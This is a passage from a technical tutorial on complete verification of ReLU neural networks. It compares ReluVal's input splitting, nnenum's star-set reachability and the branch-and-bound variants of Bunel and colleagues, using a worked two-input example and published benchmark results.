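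ReluVal also rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so that floating-point errors cannot produce a false proof. Wang and colleagues found that some counterexamples that Reluplex reported were false because of rounding.

### Where to cut the box

If the bound does not settle the property, ReluVal evaluates the network at the midpoint of the box. As the boxes shrink, checking their midpoints becomes a systematic search for counterexamples. ReluVal found counterexamples to all 40 false ACAS Xu properties tested, while a well-known gradient-based attack, run from 50 random starting points, found them for 24.

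If the midpoint is not a counterexample, ReluVal must choose an input dimension to halve. It first computes an interval for the slope of f with respect to each input, working backwards from the output. The derivative of a ReLU is 1 if it is active, 0 if it is inactive, and between 0 and 1 if it is unstable. In the running example, let a and b be the unknown derivatives of the two ReLUs. The slope with respect to x1 is −a − 0.5·b, which is between −1.5 and 0. The slope with respect to x2 is −a + 0.5·b, which is between −1 and 0.5.

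The branching score of a dimension is the largest absolute slope times the width of the box:

score of x1 = 1.5 · 2 = 3,  score of x2 = 1 · 2 = 2.

ReluVal would therefore halve x1. The absolute value matters because the paper's pseudocode, which multiplies the width by only the upper end of the slope interval, would give x1 a score of 0 here. The formula above follows the paper's text.

ReluVal also uses the slope intervals to narrow the search for the minimum. If an interval does not contain both positive and negative numbers, f only rises or only falls in that input, so its minimum lies at one end of that input's range and ReluVal checks only the two ends. This is already enough in the running example. Since f never rises with x1, its minimum lies at x1 = 1, where the ReLU inputs are 1 + x2 and 1 − x2. Neither can be negative, so f = 0.75 − 0.5·x2 ≥ 0.25.

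### Cutting the running example

To see what cutting does by itself, leave this check aside and use the triangle relaxation as the bound. While x2 keeps its full range from −1 to 1, the two ReLU inputs x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 have the same range, so one column of intermediate bounds is enough:

| Range of x1 | Input z of each ReLU | Chord | Lower bound on f |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | −2 to 2 | h ≤ (z + 2)/2 | −0.25 |
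| −1 to 0 | −2 to 1 | h ≤ (z + 2)/3 | 1.08 |
| 0 to 1 | −1 to 2 | h ≤ 2(z + 1)/3 | −0.08 |
| 0 to 0.5 | −1 to 1.5 | h ≤ 0.6(z + 1) | 0.60 |
| 0.5 to 1 | −0.5 to 2 | h ≤ 0.8(z + 0.5) | 0.05 |

In the last row, for instance, the two chords give

f ≥ 2.25 − 0.8·(x1 + x2 + 0.5) − 0.4·(x1 − x2 + 0.5) = 1.65 − 1.2·x1 − 0.4·x2,

which is 0.05 at (1, 1). The proof consists of three boxes, those for x1 from −1 to 0, from 0 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 1, and takes five bound computations. Splitting the second ReLU took three. Both ReLUs remain unstable in every box, so the property is proved without fixing a single phase.

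ReluVal's own score would lead to different cuts. In the box where x1 runs from 0 to 1, the slope intervals are unchanged, but the range of x1 is now half as wide as that of x2. The scores are 1.5 for x1 and 2 for x2, so the second cut goes through x2. The proof then has four boxes instead of three. With the same rule but ReluVal's looser bound in place of the triangle, the proof needs seven boxes.

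One cut changed the intermediate bounds of both ReLUs, and in a deep network it would change the bounds in every layer. A smaller box gives narrower ranges in the first layer and hence smaller triangles, which give narrower ranges in the second layer, and so on to the output. *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* (Rubies-Royo, Calandra and colleagues, 2019) expresses this in terms of linear programs, where a cut removes points from the feasible region of every program that computes an intermediate bound, so no lower bound can fall and no upper bound can rise.

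### Speed against Reluplex

Wang and colleagues compared ReluVal with Reluplex on the ten original ACAS Xu properties and five new ones. They report an average speedup of 200 times. ReluVal finished checking the first property on all 45 networks in about four hours, while Reluplex spent more than five days and could not settle it for four of them.

The individual speedups range from 1 to 24,580, with a median of 107. Total running time over all fifteen properties fell by a factor of only about 8.5, though this is a lower bound because some Reluplex runs timed out. ReluVal spent two-thirds of its total time on one property, on which it was no faster than Reluplex. That property is false for nearly all the networks, so checking it mostly means finding counterexamples. On the other properties, part of ReluVal's advantage may come from hardware, since it can check separate boxes in parallel and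 the server had 16 cores.

Symbolic intervals contributed most, cutting the average depth of the search tree by 49% and the running time by 99.99% compared with plain interval arithmetic. Choosing cuts by score rather than taking the inputs in turn reduced the depth by only 11% but the running time by up to 96%. A small reduction in depth can save a lot of time because each extra level can double the number of boxes.

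### How many boxes input splitting can need

Suppose that f is at least m everywhere in the input region and that the error of the bound is at most K times the width of the box. On a box of width s, the bound is then at least m − K·s, which is positive as soon as s is smaller than m/K. If the region has width w, this takes about wK/m boxes along each dimension, and with d inputs the total is

(wK/m)^d.

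For w = 2, K = 10 and m = 0.1, there are 200 boxes per dimension. Two inputs give 40,000 boxes and five give 3.2·10^11. For an image with 784 pixels, the number of boxes has more than 1,800 digits.

Wang and colleagues prove that the error of interval arithmetic shrinks in proportion to 1/N when each input dimension is cut into N pieces. But this produces N^d boxes for an input with d dimensions. The constant of proportionality can also be large in a deep network, because each layer can widen the intervals again.

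Real runs need far fewer boxes, as the running example shows. The gap between a ReLU and its chord is at most a quarter of u − l. In a square box of width s, the input of each ReLU has a range of 2s, so each gap is at most s/2, and with the weights 1 and 0.5 the total error is at most 0.75·s. With K = 0.75, m = 0.25 and w = 2, the formula gives an upper bound of 6² = 36 boxes. Three were enough, mainly because f is close to its minimum only near one corner. In the left half of the region f is never below 1.25, and one large box covers it. Small boxes also make more ReLUs stable, and a stable ReLU adds no error. The score also avoids cuts along inputs that hardly affect the output.

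With gradient scores and the triangle relaxation, Rubies-Royo and colleagues needed 5,241 subproblems to prove the first property on all 45 ACAS Xu networks, or about 116 per network. Images are harder to verify. On a digit classifier with 784 inputs, ReluVal proved robustness for 956 of 1,000 images when each pixel could change by 1, but for only 721 when it could change by 2, and more runs timed out as the region grew. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) gives exponential growth in the number of subproblems as the reason input splitting is intractable for image classification.

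*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for networks with a fixed number of layers and n hidden neurons, the worst-case running time of any exact method must include a factor of n raised to a power proportional to d. The result assumes the exponential time hypothesis, the widely held assumption that 3-SAT takes exponential time. Listing all the linear pieces of the network achieves this lower bound, and its running time does not depend on m, whereas input splitting slows down as m shrinks.

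Input splitting may never finish if the minimum of f on the box is exactly 0, because the sub-box that contains the minimum point never gets a positive lower bound and the midpoints may never land on that point. In the other two cases the run ends. If the property is true, f has a positive minimum and the argument above applies. If f is negative somewhere, it is negative on a whole neighbourhood, and some midpoint eventually falls inside it. In practice, ReluVal stops after a preset number of iterations and reports a timeout.

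### Scores that measure the relaxation

A score is only a guess at the best cut, and finding the best one can take a great deal of computation. *Towards Optimal Branching of Linear and Semidefinite Relaxations* (2021) proves that a closely related problem, choosing the first-layer splits that minimise the error of the linear-programming relaxation, is NP-hard.

Rubies-Royo and colleagues object that ReluVal's score measures the wrong thing. The upper limit on the slope may be loose, or f may reach it only in a tiny part of the box. More importantly, the error comes from the relaxed ReLUs, and a large slope does not imply a large error. For example, an input that affects f strongly but only through stable ReLUs has a high score, but halving its range leaves every triangle unchanged, and the half that contains the worst corner keeps the old bound.

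Their alternative estimates how much each cut would shrink the triangles. A linear program has a shadow price for each constraint, which is the rate at which the optimum changes when that constraint moves. Solvers return these prices together with the solution. Since linear programs already supply the intermediate bounds l and u, the prices show how fast each bound would change if one face of the input box moved inwards. For deeper layers, the method also accounts for the changes in the layers before. It then extrapolates to a face that has moved to the centre of the box, and adds up over all hidden ReLUs

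max(0, u) · (−min(0, l)),

using the estimated new bounds. Each term is twice the area of that ReLU's triangle, and it is zero if the ReLU would become stable. The method picks the cut with the smallest sum.

In the experiments, both scores used the same linear-programming bounds, so any difference is due to the choice of cuts. Each network had a three-hour time limit. The new score reduced the number of subproblems from 5,241 to 4,541 for the first ACAS Xu property, and from 464 to 164 for the third. It also completed one property on which the gradient score ran out of time. On another property, which is false, it increased the number of subproblems from 95 to 245. Rubies-Royo and colleagues report shorter running times on eight of the ten properties.

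The alternative also has a weakness, because it does not account for how much each ReLU affects the output. In the running example, the sum is 8 before any split and 4 after halving the range of either input, so x1 and x2 tie even though the first ReLU has twice the weight of the second.

The bounds it relies on are also slow to compute. On the property it failed to complete, the search using the gradient score processed about 1,800 subproblems in three hours, or roughly six seconds each. ReluVal settled the same property in 47 seconds with much looser bounds. Its 16 cores account for only part of the difference.

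Linear bound propagation offers a compromise that takes little compute. The 2026 tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* describes two rules for input splitting in α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2025 competition. One rule splits the longest edge of the box. The other splits the most sensitive dimension, which it finds from the linear lower bound on f that the verifier has already computed. The coefficients of this bound reflect both the slopes of the chords and the weights of the ReLUs. In the running example, the first bound is 0.75 − 0.75·x1 − 0.25·x2, and multiplying the size of each coefficient by the box's width in that dimension gives 1.5 for x1 and 0.5 for x2. For x1 between 0 and 1, the bound is 1.25 − x1 − x2/3, and the products are 1 and 0.67. The second rule therefore splits x1 both times, which gives the proof with three boxes.

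## nnenum: splitting reachable sets at each ReLU

The verifiers described so far bound f from below or search for an input at which it is not positive. A reachability method instead propagates the whole input region through the network, layer by layer, to compute the set of all outputs the network can produce for that region. It then checks whether this set intersects the unsafe set, which is the set of outputs that violate the property. For a margin function, each output is a single number, and the unsafe set is all numbers that are not positive.

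nnenum (short for "neural network enumeration") is a verifier that can compute the output set of a ReLU network exactly. Bak, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, present this exact mode, which cuts the current set in two at every ReLU that could be in either phase. The full tool also uses relaxations to drop a set before it reaches the output, which brings it much closer to branch and bound.

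### Star sets

A polytope is a set described by finitely many linear inequalities, such as a box or a triangle. Multiplying a polytope by a weight matrix is slow, because the usual method converts the inequalities to corner points and back. Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, avoid this conversion by using star sets. A star set is the image of a polytope under a linear map plus a constant:

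{ c + Vα : Aα ≤ d }.

Here c is a vector, V is a matrix, and α ranges over the polytope Aα ≤ d. For the input region, c is 0 and V is the identity matrix, so α is simply the input x. The operations that a network requires are then easy:

- A layer with weights W and biases b changes c to Wc + b and V to WV. The inequalities on α stay the same.
- Restricting the set to points whose i-th coordinate is at least 0 adds one inequality on α.
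- Finding the lowest or highest value of a coordinate takes one linear program over α.

Because α still stands for the network's input, each of these linear programs has only one variable per network input, which makes five for ACAS Xu.

A stable ReLU either leaves its coordinate unchanged or sets it to 0, and both are linear maps. An unstable ReLU keeps positive values and sets negative ones to 0, which no single linear map can do. The method therefore splits the set in two. It leaves the part where the ReLU's input is at least 0 unchanged and sets the coordinate to 0 in the other part, and both resulting sets are star sets.

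In the running example, the first layer turns the box into a diamond of points (z1, z2) with corners (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). The first ReLU cuts the diamond along z1 = 0. The right half stays a triangle, while the left half collapses onto the line segment from (0, −2) to (0, 2). The second ReLU cuts both pieces along z2 = 0, which leaves four sets of ReLU outputs (h1, h2):

| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Set of (h1, h2) | Range of f |
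|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) | 0.25 to 2.25 |
| active | inactive | segment from (0, 0) to (2, 0) | 0.25 to 2.25 |
| inactive | active | segment from (0, 0) to (0, 2) | 1.25 to 2.25 |
| inactive | inactive | point (0, 0) | 2.25 |

The output set is the interval from 0.25 to 2.25. It contains no number that is 0 or less, so the property holds.

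### Following every path

A path is a combination of ReLU phases that at least one input produces. In its exact mode, nnenum follows every path, one neuron at a time. It keeps a list of unfinished sets and records each one's position in the network. It takes a set from the list, applies the next ReLU, and puts the one or two resulting sets back. Once a set has passed through the last layer, nnenum solves a linear program to check whether the set intersects the unsafe set. If the two intersect, the run stops with a counterexample.

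nnenum has to split ReLUs in layer order, because a hidden unit is a linear function of the input only when all ReLUs in earlier layers have a fixed phase. This order lets nnenum compute the exact range of the next unit over the current set, so it splits only when both phases are possible and never creates an empty subproblem.

A network with N ReLUs has at most 2^N paths, but usually far fewer. On one ACAS Xu problem, nnenum followed 338,600 paths through a network with 300 ReLUs. Even so, the original star-set program was slow. Tran and colleagues report that, running on 90 processor cores, it was on average 19 times faster than Reluplex. On a problem that they also timed with a single core, it took 790 seconds, while Reluplex took 653.

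Most of the running time goes into linear programs that determine whether a ReLU's input can be positive, negative or both. The simplest version makes two copies of the set, restricts the input to positive values in one and negative values in the other, and checks whether each copy still contains a point. Computing the minimum and maximum of the input is faster. Storing one known point of each set speeds this up further. If that point gives the ReLU a positive input, nnenum only has to compute the minimum, which takes one linear program.

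Zonotopes can make even that linear program unnecessary. A zonotope is the image of a box under a linear map plus a constant, and its lowest and highest values can be computed with a simple sum, without a linear program. nnenum stores a zonotope that contains the star set. If the zonotope's values all have the same sign, so do the star set's. Cutting a zonotope in two does not in general give two zonotopes, so nnenum originally left the zonotope unchanged when it split the star set. A later improvement, contraction, shrinks the underlying box where the new inequality allows it.

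Bak and colleagues tested these changes on the first four ACAS Xu properties for 45 networks, a total of 180 problems, each with a ten-minute limit. In the table below, each row adds one change to the row above. The last two columns give the running times for two true properties.

| Version | Problems solved, of 180 | Property 2, network 1-1 | Property 3, network 1-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 90 | over 600 s | 534 s |
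| Depth-first search | 124 | over 600 s | 533 s |
| Minimum and maximum instead of copies | 131 | 404 s | 233 s |
| One known point per set | 147 | 159 s | 116 s |
| Zonotopes | 147 | 165 s | 65 s |
| Ranges for a whole layer at once | 152 | 128 s | 50 s |
| Contraction | 166 | 46 s | 43 s |
| 12 parallel threads | 180 | 10 s | 9 s |

Breadth-first search takes all sets through one neuron before moving to the next, while depth-first search follows one path to the output before starting another. The 34 additional problems that depth-first search solved all have counterexamples, which it can find after a few paths. If the property is true, the program must follow every path, so the order hardly matters.

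Zonotopes alone did not increase the number of solved problems. They nearly halved the time for property 3 on network 1-2 but did not help with property 2 on network 1-1. After many splits, an uncut zonotope is much larger than the star set inside it, so its range usually includes both positive and negative values and nnenum still has to solve the linear program. Contracting the zonotope removes some of this excess size.

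The simple form of contraction that nnenum uses can leave the box larger than necessary. In the running example, the splits x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0 together imply x1 ≥ 0, so the box could shrink to half its width. But neither inequality implies this alone, and simple contraction uses only the newest one. A more accurate form uses all the inequalities but requires solving two linear programs per input dimension. It solved only 157 problems, compared with 166 for the simple form.

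All these versions follow the same paths, so the gains come from processing each path faster. On the problem with 338,600 paths, nnenum took 88 seconds and NNV, the tool of Tran and colleagues, took 12,576 seconds. Unlike ReluVal, nnenum does not guard against rounding errors. Bak and colleagues explain that they had no fast linear programming solver that rounded outwards.

### Enumeration without a bound

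In terms of branch and bound, the current set is the subproblem, and each split fixes the next unstable ReLU. But the exact mode has no bounding step before the end of a path. It can be made to fit the scheme by giving every unfinished subproblem a lower bound of minus infinity, but then only subproblems that contain no inputs can be pruned.

Branching usually has a different purpose. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2021) describes it as creating subproblems on which an incomplete verifier is more likely to succeed. In its exact mode, nnenum has no incomplete verifier and splits a ReLU only because both phases are possible. Liu and colleagues accordingly class exact reachability as a method without search.

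The first ACAS Xu property shows how much work the missing bound can cause. It requires that the score for "clear of conflict" never exceed 1,500, but on network 1-1 the score always stays below 1. Neurify, the successor of ReluVal, proved the property there in 0.1 seconds with a coarse relaxation, while nnenum followed every path and took 10 seconds with 12 threads. On network 4-6, Neurify took 22 seconds and nnenum took 408. All 14 problems that nnenum could not solve on a single thread concern this property.

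Computing bounds can also slow the search if most of them are too loose to prune anything. On the problem with 338,600 paths, Neurify took 393 seconds, more than four times as long as nnenum. It also failed to prove the second property within ten minutes on two networks where nnenum took 83 and 125 seconds.

Image classifiers usually have too many paths to enumerate. Tran and colleagues tried the exact method on five handwritten-digit classifiers. On the smallest, with 140 neurons, the method proved robustness to changes of up to 0.0058 per pixel, compared with 0.0048 for a relaxation with star sets. For larger changes it ran out of memory. On the other four networks, with 250 to 4,000 neurons, it reached the one-hour time limit. Bak and colleagues consider enumeration the wrong approach for such networks and expect relaxation followed by refinement to work better.

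### Relaxing before splitting

A star set can also pass through an unstable ReLU without a split. Tran and colleagues add a new variable for the ReLU's output, constrained by the three inequalities of the triangle relaxation, which gives one larger star set instead of two exact ones. If they do this at every unstable ReLU, the whole network needs only one set, and minimising f over it amounts to solving Planet's linear program before any phase is fixed.

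Bak and colleagues found that this relaxation alone proved only 68 of the 180 ACAS Xu problems. Exact enumeration also solved those quickly, so the relaxation saved at most about two seconds on any of them. In *Geometric Path Enumeration Methods for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, Bak (2020) remarks that neither splitting nor relaxing is always better at a ReLU, and combines the two.

The full tool first tries to prove the property with a relaxation. It splits a ReLU only if this fails, and then tries again on the two smaller sets. On the running example, this goes as follows:

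1. For the whole box, the triangle relaxation gives f ≥ −0.25, so the program splits the first ReLU.
2. If the first ReLU is inactive, only the second needs its chord, and f ≥ 1.75 − 0.25·x1 + 0.25·x2. On the half of the box where x1 + x2 ≤ 0, this is at least 1.25. The program discards the set without splitting the second ReLU.
3. If the first ReLU is active, f ≥ 1.75 − 1.25·x1 − 0.75·x2, which is still −0.25 at (1, 1). The program splits the second ReLU, and both resulting sets have a minimum of 0.25.

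The proof has three final sets instead of four. Splitting the second ReLU first would have left only two, but it comes second in the fixed order. Renumbering the two neurons would save a split without changing the network. Choosing which ReLU to split by score avoids this dependence on numbering.

With this change, the method is branch and bound with ReLU splitting. The relaxation's output set supplies the bound, and the verifier prunes a subproblem when that set does not intersect the unsafe set. However, *nnenum* (2021) reports that a direct implementation made the verifier slower, because relaxation errors cascade. A triangle in one layer widens the ranges in the next, so more ReLUs there appear unstable and need triangles too. The tool therefore depends on further optimisations, including several relaxations that require different amounts of computation. *The Second International Verification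 of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) lists three types of zonotope alongside star sets with triangles, and *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) adds linear bounds similar to CROWN's.

The combination worked well. According to Bak's online documentation for the tool, *nnenum*, it was the only entrant in the 2020 competition to verify all the ACAS Xu problems, each in under 10 seconds. The exact mode had taken 408 seconds on the slowest of the 180 problems above, and 5,948 seconds to find a counterexample to property 7, which is not among them. Different hardware may explain part of the improvement. A faster search for counterexamples may have helped with false properties such as property 7, but it cannot explain the improvement on the 408-second problem, where the property is true.

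### One output set for many properties

A verifier that prunes loses one advantage of exact reachability. The exact output set does not depend on the property, so a verifier can compute it once and compare it with many unsafe sets. Tran and colleagues point out that Reluplex must repeat its whole search for each new property on the same input region. Branch and bound on a margin function must do so too, because the property is part of f.

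The exact output set also identifies every input that violates a property. Each star set at the output still uses the variables α, which represent the input, so adding the unsafe set's inequalities to those on α gives all the counterexamples on that path. Tran and colleagues did this for a property that one ACAS Xu network violates. Of the 421 star sets in the output set, 60 intersected the unsafe set, and constructing the complete set of counterexamples from those 60 took about one second.

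Branch and bound normally stops at the first counterexample, and nnenum does so even in its exact mode. When a relaxation ends a path early, it proves only that no output on that path violates the property being checked. In the running example, the discarded half of the box has outputs from 1.25 to 2.25. The lower bound of 1.25 proves that f is positive there, but checking a different property, such as f ≤ 2, would need a new calculation.

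## Input splitting against ReLU splitting: the 2018 and 2020 experiments

ReluVal and Reluplex differ in their bounds, their splits and the number of processor cores they use, so we can't tell from their running times how much the kind of split matters. To separate these effects, Bunel and colleagues wrote one branch-and-bound program and changed one part of it at a time. They presented the first results at a conference in 2018. In their 2020 article, they added image classifiers, artificial networks with a built-in difficulty, and a better rule for choosing which ReLU to split.

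### Five variants of one program

Every variant takes the open subproblem with the smallest lower bound first, and computes that bound by solving a linear program with the triangle relaxation. The differences lie mainly in the split and in the intermediate bounds:

| Variant | Splits | Choice of split | Intermediate bounds in each subproblem |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaB | inputs | longest edge of the box | linear programs for all ReLUs |
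| BaBSB | inputs | dimension whose worse half has the best quick bound | linear programs for all ReLUs |
| reluBaB | ReLUs | first unstable ReLU in the earliest layer that has one | linear programs for all ReLUs |
| BaBSR | ReLUs | highest score | interval arithmetic or the quick bound, whichever is tighter |
| BaBSRL | ReLUs | highest score | linear programs for one layer, otherwise as in BaBSR |

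The quick bound, from Wong and Kolter's work on robust optimisation, is a form of linear bound propagation in which the lines above and below an unstable ReLU both have the slope of the chord. BaBSB computes it for both halves of every input dimension, so choosing one split takes 2d quick bounds in a network with d inputs. BaBSR instead scores each ReLU by a rough estimate of how much the quick bound would rise if that ReLU were split. One backward pass through the network gives all the scores.

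On the running example, BaBSB's first choice is a tie because it compares only the worse halves. Halving x1 gives quick bounds of 1.08 and −0.08, and halving x2 gives 0.58 and −0.08. Suppose it halves x1. In the half where x1 runs from 0 to 1, halving x1 again gives a bound of 0.05 on the worse half, and halving x2 gives a bound of exactly 0. BaBSB therefore halves x1 again, and the proof has three boxes. BaB halves x2, which is now the longer edge. Since a bound of 0 is not positive, BaB has to halve once more and ends with four boxes. reluBaB makes the same two splits as nnenum and ends with three subproblems.

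### ACAS Xu: five inputs

The first large test used 188 properties of the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of two hours per property on a single processor core. Reluplex settled 149 of them (79.26%). BaBSB settled 185 (98.40%) within one hour and matched Reluplex's total in roughly a hundredth of the time.

The other variants help to explain this lead. BaB and reluBaB use the same bounds and differ only in what they split, and their results were close. BaBSB differs from BaB only in how it chooses the dimension to split, and this accounted for a significant part of the gap. Most of the remaining gain came from recomputing the intermediate bounds, which reluBaB does and Planet does not.

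The kind of split therefore contributed little by itself. Bunel and colleagues argue that input splitting helps indirectly, because each subproblem is still a box, the kind of region the quick bound was designed for. BaBSB can therefore compare all possible input splits with little computation. A ReLU split instead adds a constraint that usually runs diagonally through the box.

The test did not include a ReLU-splitting method that chose its splits equally carefully. The 2020 article introduced BaBSR but left it out of the ACAS Xu comparison, because on small networks it is practical to compute tighter intermediate bounds than BaBSR uses. The ACAS Xu results are therefore good evidence that choosing splits carefully helps, but weak evidence that splitting inputs works better than splitting ReLUs.

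BaBSB was also far slower per subproblem than the older tools. The table gives the average times, measured alongside an analysis of 20 of the properties, and the number of subproblems that each method could process in two hours at that rate:

| Method | Time per subproblem | Subproblems in two hours |
|---|---|---|
| BaBSB | 1.81 s | 4,000 |
| BaB | 2.11 s | 3,400 |
| reluBaB | 1.69 s | 4,300 |
| Reluplex | 0.30 s | 24,000 |
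| Mixed-integer solver | 0.017 s | 420,000 |
| Planet | 0.0015 s | 4,800,000 |

One BaBSB subproblem takes as long as about 1,200 Planet subproblems. Most of that time probably goes into computing the intermediate bounds, since a network with 300 ReLUs may need up to 600 linear programs per subproblem. The extra time was worthwhile on ACAS Xu because the tighter bounds allowed much earlier pruning. Choosing the input dimension carefully also cut the number of subproblems by a factor of ten compared with BaB, without raising the time per subproblem.

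Tight bounds are less useful on shallow networks. Another test used 500 properties of a network that has six inputs and two small hidden layers and predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Most methods, including Reluplex and Planet, settled all of them within about ten seconds each, while reluBaB was much slower. Bunel and colleagues also measured how the lower bound improves as the input box shrinks. Recomputing the intermediate bounds raised the lower bound on both kinds of network, but more on the deeper ACAS Xu network.

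### Handwritten digits: 784 inputs

The 2020 experiments used two classifiers of handwritten digits, each with 784 inputs, one per pixel. Both have two convolutional layers, in which each ReLU depends on only a small patch of the previous layer, followed by two fully connected layers. The smaller network has 1,226 ReLUs and was tested on 1,200 robustness properties that allow changes of 0.11 to 0.14 per pixel. The larger network has 4,804 ReLUs and was tested on 1,000 properties that allow changes of 0.14 to 0.175. The time limit was one hour.

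A preliminary round covered only easy properties, meaning those that the mixed-integer solver Gurobi settled within 100 seconds. Planet, Reluplex, Neurify and reluBaB settled none of them in that time. BaBSB settled some but did much worse than Gurobi. Only BaBSR and ERAN, a verifier from ETH Zurich that also solves a mixed-integer program, performed about as well as Gurobi or better.

reluBaB failed because its bounds take too long to compute. Even on the smaller network, a linear program for the output takes 0.17 seconds. Solving two programs of this size for each of the 1,226 ReLUs would take about seven minutes for a single subproblem. Programs for the early layers are smaller, so the true figure is lower, but little time remains for branching within 100 seconds. BaBSR solves one linear program per subproblem and uses rough bounds for the hidden layers. BaBSB uses linear programs for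 its intermediate bounds, as reluBaB does, but it settled some properties where reluBaB settled none. ReLU splitting alone therefore cannot explain the success of BaBSR, which also depended on faster bounds and a better choice of ReLU.

A rough calculation shows a further problem with input splitting on images. In the smaller network, each pixel affects at most 16 of the 784 ReLUs in the first layer, and each of these ReLUs depends on 16 pixels. If the weights are of similar size, halving the range of one pixel narrows the input ranges of those 16 ReLUs by about 3% and leaves the other 768 unchanged. In ACAS Xu, halving the range of one of the five inputs narrows the input ranges of all 50 ReLUs in the first layer by about 10%. BaBSB also must compute 1,568 quick bounds to choose each pixel to split.

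In the full test, BaBSR did best overall. On the smaller network it was well ahead of Gurobi on easy properties, but the lead shrank as the properties became harder, and Gurobi was slightly ahead on the hardest. On the larger network BaBSR led throughout, especially on false properties. BaBSR and Gurobi used the same intermediate bounds, so these cannot explain the difference between them. ERAN was the weakest of the three on the smaller network but beat Gurobi on the larger one, possibly because it computes tighter intermediate bounds.

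Bunel and colleagues suspect that BaBSR's scores become unreliable after many splits. This would explain why it lost its lead only on the smaller network. An hour allows about 21,000 linear programs on that network but fewer than 1,800 on the larger one, where each takes more than two seconds. The search on the larger network may have ended before the scores deteriorated.

A later test confirmed that BaBSB does poorly on images. In *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in CPU-based Local Robustness Verification*, König, Bosman and colleagues gave five verifiers an hour on one core for each query. On handwritten digits, BaBSB settled 358 of 2,500 queries, including some that none of the other four could settle. The best tool, VeriNet, settled 1,799. On small colour photographs, BaBSB settled 307 of 2,500, all of which other tools also settled.

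### TwinStream: few inputs, correlated ReLUs

The TwinStream networks show that input splitting can do poorly even when a network has few inputs. Each consists of two copies of a random network that receive the same input. The last layer subtracts one copy's output from the other's and adds a positive constant m, so the output is always m. The property to be verified, that the output is positive, is obviously true, but a relaxation that treats each ReLU separately does not capture that the copies agree. Bunel and colleagues built 81 such networks, with 5, 10 or 25 inputs and at most 25 hidden units per layer in each copy.

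Gurobi settled the most properties, and the two input splitters, BaB and BaBSB, settled the fewest. Among the ReLU splitters, BaBSRL did better than both BaBSR and reluBaB. Reluplex reported false counterexamples for several networks.

A network with two inputs and one ReLU in each copy shows the difficulty:

f(x) = m + ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2), on the box −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1, −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1.

Both ReLUs have l = −2 and u = 2. At x1 + x2 = 0, the triangle relaxation allows the first ReLU to output 0 and the second to output 1, so the bound is m − 1. The relaxation is exact on boxes that lie on one side of the line x1 + x2 = 0, but both ReLUs stay unstable in every box that the line passes through. For m = 0.01, the bound on such a box is positive only if the gap between the ReLU and its chord is below 0.01. The part of the line inside a box that meets this condition spans at most 0.02 in x1. The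 whole line spans 2, so input splitting needs at least 100 boxes. With d inputs, the line becomes a surface of dimension d − 1, and the number of boxes grows exponentially with d.

A ReLU split cuts along this line directly. If the first ReLU is active, x1 + x2 is at least 0, so the second is active too. A verifier that recomputes the second ReLU's bounds with linear programs finds l = 0 and obtains the exact value m. The same happens in the inactive phase, so one split is enough.

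With rough bounds this advantage disappears. Interval arithmetic on the unchanged box still gives l = −2 for the second ReLU, and the lower bound stays at m − 1 until the verifier splits that ReLU as well. BaBSR's score has a related weakness, because it estimates the effect of a split as if all other ReLUs stayed the same, although fixing one ReLU here also fixes its copy. reluBaB's bounds are tighter but take too long to compute. BaBSRL uses linear programs for only one layer, which gives tighter bounds than BaBSR with much less computation than reluBaB. *Fast and Complete* (2020) uses a one-input version of this network to show that a verifier with fast bounds must also check whether its splits contradict each other.

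Gurobi's lead may come from its own cuts and presolve, which can use relations between ReLUs that the triangle relaxation misses, but the experiment did not measure their effect separately. Bunel and colleagues expect Gurobi to scale poorly and think BaBSRL might be better for large networks with correlated layers. They also warn that networks with random weights may not represent trained ones.

### Separating inputs from ReLUs

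The digit classifiers have both more inputs and more ReLUs than ACAS Xu, so the results above do not show which of the two makes input splitting fail. Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues (2020), in *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks*, provide a useful comparison, because some of their networks have many inputs but few ReLUs. They used Marabou, a solver built on the Reluplex algorithm, and divided each problem either by input ranges or by ReLU phases before solving the parts on eight cores. They also ran Marabou on the undivided problem with one core. The table shows how many problems each version settled within an hour:

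| Networks | Inputs | ReLUs | Undivided | Divided by inputs | Divided by ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 180 problems | 5 | 300 | 141 | 175 | 170 |
| TinyTaxiNet, 200 problems | 128 or 2,048 | 176 or 128 | 175 | 144 | 181 |
| Handwritten digits, 300 problems | 784 | 100 to 400 | 151 | 97 | 203 |

TinyTaxiNet estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from a camera image. Its networks have fewer ReLUs than those of ACAS Xu, yet input splitting worked much worse on them than ReLU splitting. On both kinds of image network, input splitting did worse than not splitting at all, despite the eight cores. This suggests that the number of inputs is the main cause. Wu and colleagues explain that when there are many inputs, narrowing the range of one rarely fixes the phase of a ReLU. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) points out that a ReLU split can restrict several inputs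 at once, because most ReLUs depend on more than one.

On ACAS Xu the two divisions differ by only five problems, in line with the small gap between BaB and reluBaB. Under either division, Marabou then splits ReLUs inside each part, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the division. Marabou also used symbolic intervals to tighten bounds only when a network had at most ten inputs.

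Unstable ReLUs matter mainly because they make the bounds slower to compute. Each one adds linear programs and makes the later programs larger. The larger digit classifier has about four times as many ReLUs as the smaller one, but its linear programs take more than ten times as long. Slower bounds are worthwhile only if they reduce the number of subproblems by a larger factor than they increase the time spent on each.

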